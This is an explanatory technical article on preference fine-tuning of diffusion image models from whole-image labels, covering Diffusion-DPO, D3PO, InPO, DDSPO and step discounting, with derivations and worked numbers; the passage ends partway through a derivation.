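# Preference learning for diffusion models from labels on whole images

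## How diffusion models work and what a label on a whole image records

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. Most open text-to-image systems, including the Stable Diffusion family, are diffusion models or close relatives of them. Developers first train the model on a very large collection of captioned images. Many then fine-tune it on human preferences so that its images look better to people and match the prompt more closely. The preferences usually come as preference pairs, in which a person has marked one of two images from the same prompt as the winner and the other as the loser. This mark is a holistic label, which records a single judgement on the finished images but not which qualities decided it.

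A diffusion model makes an image in dozens of separate passes, and training has to adjust what the network does in each one. The person labeling the image judges only the finished result, so anyone training on these labels must first decide what a label implies for each pass.

### Noising and denoising

The standard formulation is that of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. It begins with a process that needs no learning at all. Take a training image $x_0$ and add a small amount of Gaussian noise to it, then a little more, over $T$ timesteps, until nothing recognisable is left. Ho and colleagues used $T = 1000$. Because Gaussian noise added to Gaussian noise is still Gaussian, there is a shortcut to any timestep $t$:

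$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a fresh sample of standard Gaussian noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the share of the image's power that remains at timestep $t$. It falls from close to 1 at small $t$ to close to 0 near $T$.

The network learns to undo this. In each round of training the program picks an image, a timestep and some noise at random, mixes them by the formula above, and has the network guess the noise from the mixture. The loss is the squared error of the guess:

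$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,t,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $c$ is the prompt. (The models in the 2020 paper took no prompt; text-to-image models add it as a further input.)

To generate an image, the sampler starts with pure noise $x_T$ and counts $t$ down from $T$. At each timestep the network predicts the noise, the sampler subtracts a scaled portion of it, and in every pass but the last it adds back a little fresh noise. One such pass is a denoising step. A thousand passes are slow, so later samplers skip most timesteps and often use about 50. Early steps therefore have large $t$ and a lot of noise, and late steps have small $t$ and an almost clean image. Stable Diffusion runs this procedure on a compressed encoding of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the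 end, but the formulas stay the same.

One by-product matters a great deal for preference training. If the network has a guess for the noise in $x_t$, then rearranging the mixing formula gives a guess for the clean image:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

$\hat{x}_0$ is the predicted final image. At an early step it is blurry, because it approximates an average over all the clean images that could have produced $x_t$ when noise was added. At a late step it is nearly the finished image. Models that score images are usually trained on clean ones and work poorly on the noisy $x_t$, so they can score $\hat{x}_0$ instead before generation ends.

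*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) describes Stable Diffusion 3, a flow-matching model. Such models connect an image $x_0$ to noise $\epsilon$ by a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$ with $t$ between 0 and 1. The network is trained to predict the velocity $\epsilon - x_0$ along this line. The usual sampler adds no fresh noise, so a method that needs several different continuations of one noisy image must first make the sampler random, as *Flow-GRPO* (2025) does.

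### Why layout comes first and detail last

When Ho and colleagues displayed the predicted final image at successive steps of generation, large-scale features appeared first and details last. They also took a noisy face from partway through generation and completed it several times with different random noise. The completions shared only large-scale features when they started from an early step, and differed only in fine details when they started from a late one.

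The explanation lies in how images and noise distribute their power. Any image is a sum of patterns of varying fineness, which engineers call spatial frequencies: low frequencies carry the large shapes and overall colour, high frequencies the edges and textures. Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, start from the fact that low frequencies in natural images have a variance orders of magnitude greater than high ones, whereas the added noise is equally strong at every frequency. The signal-to-noise ratio of frequency $i$ at timestep $t$ is therefore

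$$\mathrm{SNR}_t(i) = \frac{\bar\alpha_t\, C_i}{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

with $C_i$ the variance of that frequency across images. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a coarse pattern has $C = 100$ and a fine one $C = 0.01$. Under the noise schedule in the 2020 paper, the coarse pattern is as strong as the noise at about timestep 675, and the fine one only at about timestep 27. A sampler counting down from 1000 can make out the coarse pattern after roughly a third of the timesteps. The fine pattern stays buried until the last 3 per cent.

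This order comes from the way noise is added, and a different noising process can remove it. Falck and colleagues built an alternative that corrupts all frequencies at the same rate. The hierarchy disappeared, and the resulting models did about as well as ordinary ones on standard image benchmarks. But the models that people fine-tune on preferences use ordinary noise. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) derives the same ordering for flow-matching models, with a signal-to-noise ratio of $((1-t)/t)^2/|k|^{\alpha}$ at frequency $k$, where the positive exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast image power falls as frequency rises. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) finds a similar fall-off in the compressed encodings that modern image and video models work on, so the ordering should hold there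 as well as in pixels.

Frequencies are only a proxy for layout, such as where the dog is in the image. Cross-attention maps, which show which regions of the image the network links to a given word of the prompt, provide more direct evidence. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) finds that these maps come close to the shapes in the finished image early in denoising.

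Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, went further and intervened. They took Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into recognisable concepts, to predict where each object in the prompt would end up. They measured success as the overlap between predicted and actual regions, divided by the total area the two cover. At the very first step the overlap was already about 0.26, and by the halfway point it had mostly stopped improving. Then they edited the concepts during generation:

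| When they intervened | Trying to move an object to one quarter of the image | Trying to change the style |
|---|---|---|
| Early | The object moved | The composition changed, but the style did not take |
| Middle | The object stayed put, with some distortion | The style changed and the composition held |
| Final | Only small local details changed | Only minor texture changed |

In one middle-stage run, an attempt to relocate a book left the book where it was and turned a teacup into a second one.

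These editing experiments cover only three objects and three looks in a single older model. Some of the model's internal connections also bypass the edits, so a failed late edit is weaker evidence than a successful early one. The prediction results and the frequency argument support the same conclusion, though. Sources differ on how soon a viewer could see the layout. *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters* (2023) reports a rough outline in the predicted final image from the first step, while Tinaz and colleagues saw no sign of the layout in the output that early and found it only in the network's internal activity. The table also shows that style, a large part of what people find attractive, seems to settle in the middle steps, which complicates the simple account that early steps set the layout and late steps make the image attractive.

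### How Pick-a-Pic collected its labels

Most training methods for this problem use the *Pick-a-Pic* dataset, which Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected through a public web application. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked the preferred one or declared a tie if neither was clearly better. The application replaced the rejected image with a new one and asked again, until the user changed the prompt. A winning image could therefore appear in several consecutive pairs.

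Users chose between two images for whatever reason they had, without being given any criteria. Later papers sometimes wrongly describe them as annotators who rated the general quality of each image. Kirstain and colleagues left the choice open on purpose. They used Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit to recruit people who were making images for their own purposes, because they reasoned that paid crowd workers lack both the motivation and the original intent behind the prompt. To control quality, they required a login, capped the number of interactions, and banned people who judged implausibly fast or ran several copies of the application at once. In a pilot, they also tried four images at a time, and two images without the option of a tie, but two images with ties gave the best agreement between raters.

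The training set in the original experiments held 583,747 examples from 4,375 users. The second version, which *FestDPO* (2026) still uses, has 851,293 pairs on 58,960 prompts. The images come from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), with different settings for how strongly the prompt steers the image.

An outsider can't recover much of a user's reason for choosing between two pictures from the pictures themselves. Kirstain et al. had friends and colleagues guess the users' choices, and these "experts" scored 68.0 per cent, against 56.8 for chance (ties earn partial credit, which lifts chance above 50). The guessers saw the prompt and both images, but they didn't know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt.

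### A cat jumps on a dog

*Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) includes a pair of images that shows what a label on a whole image leaves out. The prompt is "A cat jumps on a dog". Image A has the right animals in the right arrangement, but the cat's leg merges into the dog's body. Image B has a worse layout but cleaner detail. Image A is preferred overall, and that label doesn't record that B has the cleaner detail.

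A is better than B on prompt fidelity, which is how well an image shows what the prompt asks for, but worse on detail. Prompt fidelity and detail are both preference dimensions, meaning single qualities on which images can be compared. A and B are a conflicting pair because the overall winner is worse than the loser on at least one dimension. The dataset records only that A beats B.

### From a choice to a training loss

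To learn from choices, one needs an assumption about how people make them. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. In the notation of images and prompts it reads

$$p(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \frac{e^{r(c,\,x^w)}}{e^{r(c,\,x^w)} + e^{r(c,\,x^l)}} = \sigma\big(r(c,x^w) - r(c,x^l)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $x^w$ is the winner, $x^l$ is the loser, and $\succ$ means "beats". The hidden reward function $r$ scores how well an image answers the prompt, and the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, $x^w$ has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If its reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88 per cent. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

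Each image has a single value of $r$, so A's value must combine the gain from its layout and the loss from its melted leg before the formula applies.

The older way to use this model has two stages: fit a reward model to the labels, then train the generator by reinforcement learning to earn a high reward without drifting far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, working on language models, found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on a short derivation:

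1. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, the frozen copy of the generator from before preference training. If one maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best possible generator is $\pi^*(x \mid c) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\,e^{r(c,x)/\beta}/Z(c)$, where $Z(c)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one.
2. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(c,x) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(x \mid c) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c) + \log Z(c)\big]$.
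3. $Z(c)$ is hopeless to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, both images share the prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between rewards. So it cancels.

What remains is a loss in which the generator's own probabilities play the part of the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(c,\,x^w,\,x^l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^w \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^w \mid c)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^l \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^l \mid c)}\right)\right]$$

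The expectation is over the preference pairs in the dataset, and $\pi_\theta(x \mid c)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to output $x$ for prompt $c$. Each logarithm measures how much the model has raised the probability of an output since training began. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model. With a large $\beta$, a given gap in reward leads to only a small change in probability.

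At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has the same loss, $\log 2$. Training then raises the probability of winners and lowers that of losers. It gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order, and less as the model gets them right. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make a language model degenerate.

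In the example of the cat and the dog, the loss raises the probability of all of image A, including the melted leg, and lowers the probability of all of image B, including its clean detail.

A further obstacle is that a diffusion model cannot directly compute the probability of a finished image, as a language model can for a finished text. It can reach the same image along infinitely many denoising paths, and $\pi_\theta(x \mid c)$ is an intractable integral over all of them. Diffusion-DPO, the first method to apply DPO to diffusion models on a large scale, therefore replaces $\pi_\theta(x \mid c)$ with terms for single denoising steps.

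### The scorers

Asking people is slow, so researchers rely on automatic scorers, sometimes using the same one to train a model and to judge it. Many of them build on CLIP, a pair of encoders for text and images that gives similar encodings to a picture and a caption that fits it. These recur throughout the literature:

- PickScore is a CLIP model that Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned on Pick-a-Pic, and at 70.5 per cent it predicts the users' choices slightly better than their human experts did.
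- HPSv2, the second Human Preference Score, learned from a dataset with 798,090 human choices on 433,760 image pairs, according to *BalancedDPO* (2025).
- ImageReward learned from rankings by crowd workers who, unlike the Pick-a-Pic users, followed set criteria.
- CLIPScore is the similarity between CLIP's encodings of prompt and image, with no preference data involved, and so mainly measures prompt fidelity.
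- The LAION aesthetic predictor rates how attractive an image is from its CLIP encoding, without looking at the prompt.
- MPS, the Multi-dimensional Preference Score, learned from human labels on four dimensions.
- GenEval is a benchmark of prompt fidelity that checks automatically whether the requested objects appear, in the right number, colour and position.

### Which dimensions, and which steps

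On the Pick-a-Pic test set, the aesthetic predictor scored 56.8 per cent, exactly the same as chance, and a plain CLIP model scored slightly higher, at 60.8 per cent. This suggests that neither attractiveness nor prompt fidelity, as these tools measure them, explains much of the users' choices, though the tools are crude and the evidence is weak. But Kirstain and colleagues also noticed that PickScore, which was trained on the labels, often selects a more attractive image than plain CLIP does, sometimes at the expense of prompt fidelity. We would expect this if the labels reflect both attractiveness and prompt fidelity, in proportions that vary from pair to pair.

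In *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored 10,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs on 18 sub-dimensions and found the preference data biased on several of them. SDXL also showed biases after Diffusion-DPO training on the dataset. These averages don't show how many individual pairs are conflicting, and Liang and colleagues say that number is hard to establish because it would require annotating a validation set for aesthetics alone. They suspect that conflicts are more common than one can easily list, because an image may beat its partner on one aspect of aesthetics and lose on another.

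The label also doesn't record which steps helped or hurt the image. Savani and colleagues tracked the PickScore of the predicted final image through two runs on the same prompt. Both runs ended at about the same score, but their curves crossed along the way, and each had a step where the score fell before recovering. A run that produces a good final image can therefore include bad steps that later ones repaired. Across 256 prompts, the score changed most at early steps. This fits the idea that composition matters a lot, but the predicted image is also blurriest at those steps and has the most room to change.

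These are separate problems. If A won on layout, the early steps may well be responsible, since they produce the layout. The melted leg is harder to trace. A late step may have failed to draw an edge between two bodies, or an early step may have put the bodies on top of each other and left the later ones nothing to separate. Even someone who knew for certain that A lost on detail would therefore not know which steps to correct. Identifying the steps responsible for A's win would also not show whether the user cared about the prompt or simply liked the composition.

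## Diffusion-DPO: copying one label to every denoising step

Diffusion-DPO gives every denoising step the label of the finished image. Wallace, Dang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, and later methods still use it as their baseline. Salesforce, the company behind the work, describes the aim as a model that gets better at denoising the images people preferred and relatively worse at denoising the ones they rejected. The label is copied partway through the derivation to make the DPO loss computable, not because of a theory about how steps contribute to an image.

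### From images to trajectories

Although a diffusion model cannot compute the probability of a finished image, which DPO needs, it can compute the probability of a trajectory, meaning the full sequence of noisy images from pure noise $x_T$ down to the finished image $x_0$, because the sampler takes one step at a time:

$$p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c) = p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)$$

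Each factor $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$ is a Gaussian, and the network's noise prediction fixes its centre.

Wallace and colleagues therefore compare trajectories instead of images. Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, set out the derivation in full, and it mirrors the one for language models:

1. Suppose that whole trajectories have a reward $R(c, x_{0:T})$. The reward of an image is then the average of $R$ over all the trajectories by which the model could have reached it.
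2. Maximise reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model, but measure the divergence between trajectories. It is never smaller than the divergence between finished images, so keeping it low also keeps the images close to the reference model's.
3. Continue as in ordinary DPO, with $R$ in place of the image's reward. The normalising constant cancels again.

The result is a DPO loss on trajectories:

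$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{0:T}\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{0:T}\mid c)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{0:T}\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{0:T}\mid c)}\right]\right)$$

The average runs over the trajectories by which the model could have reached the winner and the loser.

### Why training adds noise to finished images

Evaluating this loss still requires samples of the noisy images the model would have passed through on its way to a given picture, and there is no practical way to draw them. Pick-a-Pic doesn't include them, since it stores only finished pictures, many of them from models other than the one being trained. Wallace and colleagues use the noising process instead. They mix the finished winner with random noise, using the formula from pretraining, and do the same with the loser.

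This shortcut might work because pretraining teaches the network to undo this kind of noising. If the network had learned to do so perfectly, its own trajectories would have the same distribution as those made by adding noise to training images. A real network only approximates this, and fine-tuning moves it further away. But the shortcut takes very little compute, since one line of arithmetic gives a noisy version of any stored image at any timestep, without running the sampler.

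### Splitting the comparison into steps

With noised images in place, the trajectory comparison comes apart into steps. The logarithm of a product is a sum, the starting noise has the same probability under both models and drops out, and a sum over $T$ steps is $T$ times the average step. The quantity inside $\sigma$ is therefore the average of a per-step margin:

$$m_t = \beta T\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}\right]$$

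A positive $m_t$ means that, relative to the reference model, the trained model has moved further towards the winner than towards the loser at step $t$.

To compute the average exactly, training would have to run the network at up to a thousand timesteps for every pair. Jensen's inequality gets around this. The function $-\log\sigma$ is convex, so its value at an average is never more than the average of its values:

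$$-\log\sigma\big(\mathbb{E}_t[m_t]\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_t\big[-\log\sigma(m_t)\big]$$

Wallace and colleagues minimise the right-hand side, which an ordinary training loop can estimate from one random timestep at a time.

The swap changes how training assigns credit across steps. Suppose a toy model has two steps, with margins of 3 at the early step and −1 at the late one. Their average is 1, so the left-hand side is 0.31. The right-hand side is (0.05 + 1.31)/2 = 0.68, nearly all of it from the late step. Both versions push every margin upwards. On the left, the push has the same strength at both steps, $1-\sigma(1) = 0.27$, and fades once the trajectory as a whole favours the winner. On the right, it is 0.05 at the early step and 0.73 at the late one, so training pushes hardest where the model least favours the winner, even if the loser was better there. The swap turns one comparison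 of trajectories into a thousand comparisons of steps, all with the same label. The later method TailorPO comes with a proof that this label can be wrong at intermediate steps.

The last stage replaces probabilities with errors. The model's denoising step is a Gaussian, and so is the noising process when one runs it in reverse from a known image. The log-ratios then reduce to squared distances between centres, and those to squared errors in predicting noise. Write $e^w_\theta = \lVert\epsilon^w-\epsilon_\theta(x^w_t,t,c)\rVert^2$ for the trained model's error on the noised winner, $e^w_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's error on the same image, and likewise for the loser. Then

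$$m_t = \beta T\omega_t\Big[\big(e^w_{\text{ref}}-e^w_\theta\big)-\big(e^l_{\text{ref}}-e^l_\theta\big)\Big],\qquad \mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(m_t)\big]$$

In theory, the weight $\omega_t$ depends on the noise level, but in practice every step gets the same weight. For each update, the program picks a pair and a timestep, noises both images to that level, runs both models on the noised images, and adjusts the trained model.

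### One step in numbers

Suppose that the reference model has an error of 0.100 on both noised images at some step, and that the scale factor $\beta T\omega_t$ is 100. The trained model started from the same errors. After some training its error on the winner has fallen to 0.090, and its error on the loser has risen to 0.105. The margin is

$$m_t = 100\times\big[(0.100-0.090)-(0.100-0.105)\big] = 1.5$$

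and the loss is $-\log\sigma(1.5)\approx 0.20$, down from 0.69 at the start. With the label reversed, the same four errors would give a margin of −1.5 and a loss of about 1.70. The gradient changes too, since its strength is proportional to $1-\sigma(m_t)$: 0.18 with the original label, 0.82 with the reversed one. (Real runs use larger factors. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *InPO*, which proposes a successor to Diffusion-DPO, set $\beta$ to 2,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5,000 for SDXL, so much smaller changes in error count.)

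Suppose the winner is image A, in which the cat's leg merges into the dog's body, and the loser is image B, which has a worse layout but cleaner detail. At an early step, noise hides the leg, and the error mostly reflects how well the network guesses the layout. A has the better layout, so the label fits. At a late step, the layout is already visible in the noisy image, and only fine detail is left to predict. If the error falls to 0.090 on A and rises to 0.105 on B, the network has become better at drawing A's details, including the merged leg, and worse at drawing B's cleaner ones. The loss is still only 0.20. If the label at this step were for detail alone, B would be the winner and the loss would be 1.70.

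This assumes that the fused limbs took shape late. If they began early, the early label is partly wrong too. One such pair does little harm, and training on hundreds of thousands of pairs still improves detail if winners usually have better detail than losers. Training suffers on dimensions where winners are often worse than losers, because conflicting pairs pull the network in opposite directions. Semi-DPO later addressed this problem.

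The margin also doesn't show whether the model has improved. If the winner's error rises from 0.100 to 0.105 and the loser's from 0.100 to 0.120, the margin is again 1.5 and the loss again 0.20, although the model is now worse at denoising both images. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained, both errors tended to rise while the margin widened, and the generated images got worse. Its fix limits the loser's share of each update so that, to a first approximation, the winner's error cannot rise. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) reports a related failure on a toy dataset of points in eight clusters, half of them preferred. Even there, Diffusion-DPO missed the ideal distribution, and with too much training the model overfitted and stopped producing some kinds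 of output.

### The original experiments

Wallace and colleagues worked mainly with SDXL and trained it on Pick-a-Pic, using 2,048 pairs in each update. They left out the roughly 12 per cent of pairs that had no clear winner. For the evaluation, they asked human raters which image in each pair they preferred overall, which was more attractive, and which matched the text better. The raters therefore judged attractiveness and text match separately, whereas the training labels had combined them.

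According to rljclub's *Aligning Text to Image Models with Human Preferences Using Direct Preference Optimization*, a secondary summary, the raters preferred the tuned model to the original SDXL on visual appeal and prompt fidelity. They also preferred it to a larger version of SDXL that passes its output through a second network, the refiner.

This is more surprising because the training images are, on the whole, better than Stable Diffusion 1.5's but worse than SDXL's. When Lu and colleagues simply fine-tuned the two models on Pick-a-Pic images, Stable Diffusion 1.5 improved and SDXL got worse. Diffusion-DPO can improve SDXL on the same data because it learns from the difference between two images, which can be useful even when neither image is worth imitating.

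Lu and colleagues also found that Diffusion-DPO raised the median aesthetic score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 5.35 to 5.69, and its CLIPScore, which measures prompt fidelity, from 34.3 to 35.9. Copying the crude label can therefore improve both attractiveness and prompt fidelity, at least on an older model with a lot of room to improve on both. Newer open models such as Stable Diffusion 3 start from a much higher level and use flow matching, and the 2023 results are now useful mostly as a point of comparison.

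### D3PO: trajectories that the model sampled

Much of the later criticism concerns the noising shortcut. A diffusion model's real trajectories are random and usually curved, and adding independent noise to an image can produce points that the model would not pass through when generating. Kim and colleagues also object to the target. At every step, Diffusion-DPO trains the network towards the noise that leads back to one stored image, whatever the model would have done from there.

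One way to avoid the mismatch is to record what the model really does. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, proposed this under the name D3PO. The model generates two images from the same prompt and the same starting noise, in 20 steps, and the program keeps every noisy image along the way. A person then picks the better finished image. The loss at each step is

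$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}\right)\right]$$

This has the same form as the per-step loss in Diffusion-DPO, except that $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$ are noisy images that the model produced.

Yang and colleagues arrived at the same approach while trying to save memory. Applying DPO to a whole trajectory at once means keeping gradients for 20 to 50 noisy images. Each takes about 6 GB even with lightweight fine-tuning, so the total exceeds 100 GB. They therefore treated denoising as a series of decisions, as in reinforcement learning, and derived a loss for one decision at a time from the expected reward that follows it.

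D3PO copies the label just as Diffusion-DPO does. Yang and colleagues explicitly assume that if a person prefers one trajectory, every step in it is better than its counterpart in the other. They defend this by analogy with game-playing programs, which often credit every move of a won game with +1 and every move of a lost one with −1. That works in games because a program plays a huge number of them and good moves appear more often in wins than in losses, but human labels are much scarcer than games.

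The derivation also has a gap because Yang and colleagues leave out the normalising constant in the best policy at each step. This constant depends on the current noisy image, so it cancels when both runs are at the same noisy image, but they share one only at the first step.

D3PO worked well on Stable Diffusion 1.5. To improve prompt fidelity, the model generated two images for each of 4,000 prompts in each of ten rounds, and 16 people judged them. On 300 test prompts, a separate group of raters gave D3PO 55.7 per cent of their votes, the untuned model 14.7 per cent, a model fine-tuned on the preferred images 11 per cent, and one that weighted its training images by a reward model 18.7 per cent. But D3PO took about 40,000 new comparisons of images from the model in training, whereas Diffusion-DPO can use an existing dataset as it is.

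### InPO: noise that fits the image

InPO keeps the existing dataset and looks for better noise. From any noisy image $x_t$ the network can make a predicted final image in one step. Lu and colleagues choose $x_t$ so that this prediction comes close to the stored image. For that, the noise in $x_t$ must be the very noise that the network would predict:

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\;t,\;c\big)$$

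A random draw will not satisfy this equation, because at high noise levels the one-step prediction from a randomly noised image is a blur that could belong to many images. InPO solves the equation approximately with DDIM inversion. DDIM is a sampler that adds no fresh noise, so InPO can run it backwards, in ten steps, from a finished image towards noise. The loss keeps the form it has in Diffusion-DPO, with the noise that separates $x_t$ from the stored image as the target. Since a single step links $x_t$ to the image, the image's reward can be assigned directly to $x_t$ instead of being spread over a long chain.

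The median scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a standard set of 3,200 prompts were as follows:

| Model | PickScore | HPS | Training time (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 20.72 | 26.65 | – |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.27 | 27.43 | 204.8 |
| InPO, starting from the untuned model | 21.76 | 28.24 | 57.6 |
| InPO, starting from a model already fine-tuned on winners | 21.89 | 28.52 | 57.6 |

Most of the gain over Diffusion-DPO remains in the third row, where InPO starts with no advantage, so the inversion itself seems to help. PickScore was trained on the same dataset as these models, so it is likely to favor them.

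On SDXL, InPO's advantage over Diffusion-DPO is less consistent. InPO won 65.8 per cent of comparisons by HPS and 59.3 per cent by PickScore, but only 46.9 per cent by CLIPScore, and 42.3 per cent by CLIPScore on a second set of prompts. Better noise seems to have improved the general appeal of SDXL's images but made them match their prompts somewhat less closely.

*Inversion-DPO* (2025) applies the same idea to whole trajectories, which it recovers by running the reference model's sampler backwards from each finished image. For flow-matching models, *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as InPO, proposes the simpler solution of storing each image's starting noise along with the image. The trajectories of these models are nearly straight, so a point on the line between the stored noise and the finished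 image is a good estimate of the actual intermediate state. Pick-a-Pic doesn't include the starting noise, so the group had to generate new pairs for 20,000 prompts, and took the labels from a reward model, HPSv2.1, instead of from people.

None of these repairs changes the label. Better noise brings the noisy versions of the cat and dog closer to the path the model would take, but A is still the winner at every step, including the steps that draw the leg.

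### DDSPO: targets from a preferred and a dispreferred model

Kim and colleagues' method, DDSPO, changes the targets instead. Diffusion-DPO pulls the network's prediction towards $\epsilon^w$, the random noise added to the winner, and away from $\epsilon^l$, the noise added to the loser. DDSPO replaces $\epsilon^w$ with the prediction of a model representing preferred behaviour and $\epsilon^l$ with that of a model representing dispreferred behaviour, and leaves the rest of the loss unchanged. Diffusion-DPO is the special case in which the targets come from the stored images.

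Kim and colleagues get these models in two ways. With Pick-a-Pic, they fine-tune one copy of the base model on winners only and another on losers only. Without preference data, they use the reference model in both roles. Its prediction for the full prompt is the preferred target, and its prediction for a damaged prompt, such as one missing 40 to 70 per cent of its words, is the dispreferred target.

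They tested the second version on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and trained Diffusion-DPO on the same generated pairs. T2I-CompBench, like GenEval, measures prompt fidelity. FID measures how much the overall statistics of the generated images differ from those of real photographs, and lower is better.

| Model | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.425 | 0.315 | 13.05 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.484 | 0.372 | 18.02 |
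| DDSPO | 0.505 | 0.382 | 16.39 |

Diffusion-DPO already accounts for about three quarters of the gain on GenEval. These pairs are unusually easy for a copied label, since one image comes from the full prompt and the other from a damaged one, so the winner will usually be the more faithful image. The experiment also doesn't show why the new targets help. They may help because they follow the model's own way of denoising, as Kim and colleagues argue, or because a model's prediction is an average over many possible images, which makes it a steadier target than a single draw of random noise.

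On Pick-a-Pic, which does contain conflicting pairs, the first version raised SDXL's HPSv2 score to 29.09 and its PickScore to 22.71, compared with 28.55 and 22.61 for Diffusion-DPO.

For image A, the new target does less to reinforce the fused limbs, because the preferred model learned from all the winners, and fused limbs are presumably rare among them. This helps least at late steps, because DDSPO still makes its noisy inputs by adding noise to finished images. A lightly noised copy of A already shows the fused limbs, and the preferred model will probably keep them. The preferred model also learns whatever the winners have in common, so if winners in the dataset tend to be worse than losers on some dimension, DDSPO will teach that weakness too.

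## Temporal discounting: giving some steps more weight than others

The simplest way to change Diffusion-DPO is to keep the copied label but vary its weight across denoising steps. Layout forms early and detail late, so a developer who thinks layout decides most human choices can give the early steps more weight. *A Dense Reward View on Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion with Preference* (Yang, Chen and Zhou, 2024) does this with a discount factor, a standard reinforcement learning device that shrinks a reward's weight by a constant ratio at each successive step.

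### From one reward per trajectory to one per step

The derivation of Diffusion-DPO assumes a single reward for a whole trajectory. Yang, Chen and Zhou object that this treats dozens of successive decisions as one, which tends to make learning slow and unstable. They assume instead that every step has its own hidden reward $r_k$ between 0 and 1, where $k$ counts steps from the start of generation. The quality of a trajectory with $K$ steps is the discounted sum

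$$e = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\gamma^k r_k$$

A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 gives early steps more weight than later ones. The justification is a guess that people looking at a picture first check the main shapes and the match with the prompt, and look at the details only if those are right.

The rest follows DPO, with one complication:

1. Maximise the reward at each step minus $C$ times the divergence from the reference model. The constant $C$ has the same role as $\beta$ in DPO. The reward of a step is then $C$ times the log-ratio between the best model and the reference model, plus a normalising constant that depends on the current noisy image.
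2. Put the discounted sums for winner and loser into the Bradley–Terry model. As in D3PO, the normalising constants don't cancel.
3. Add to the reward a term that depends only on the noisy image. This doesn't change which model is best, and one can always choose the term so that the winner's constants add up to at least as much as the loser's. Dropping the constants can then only understate the probability that the winner wins, so training can safely maximise the understated value.

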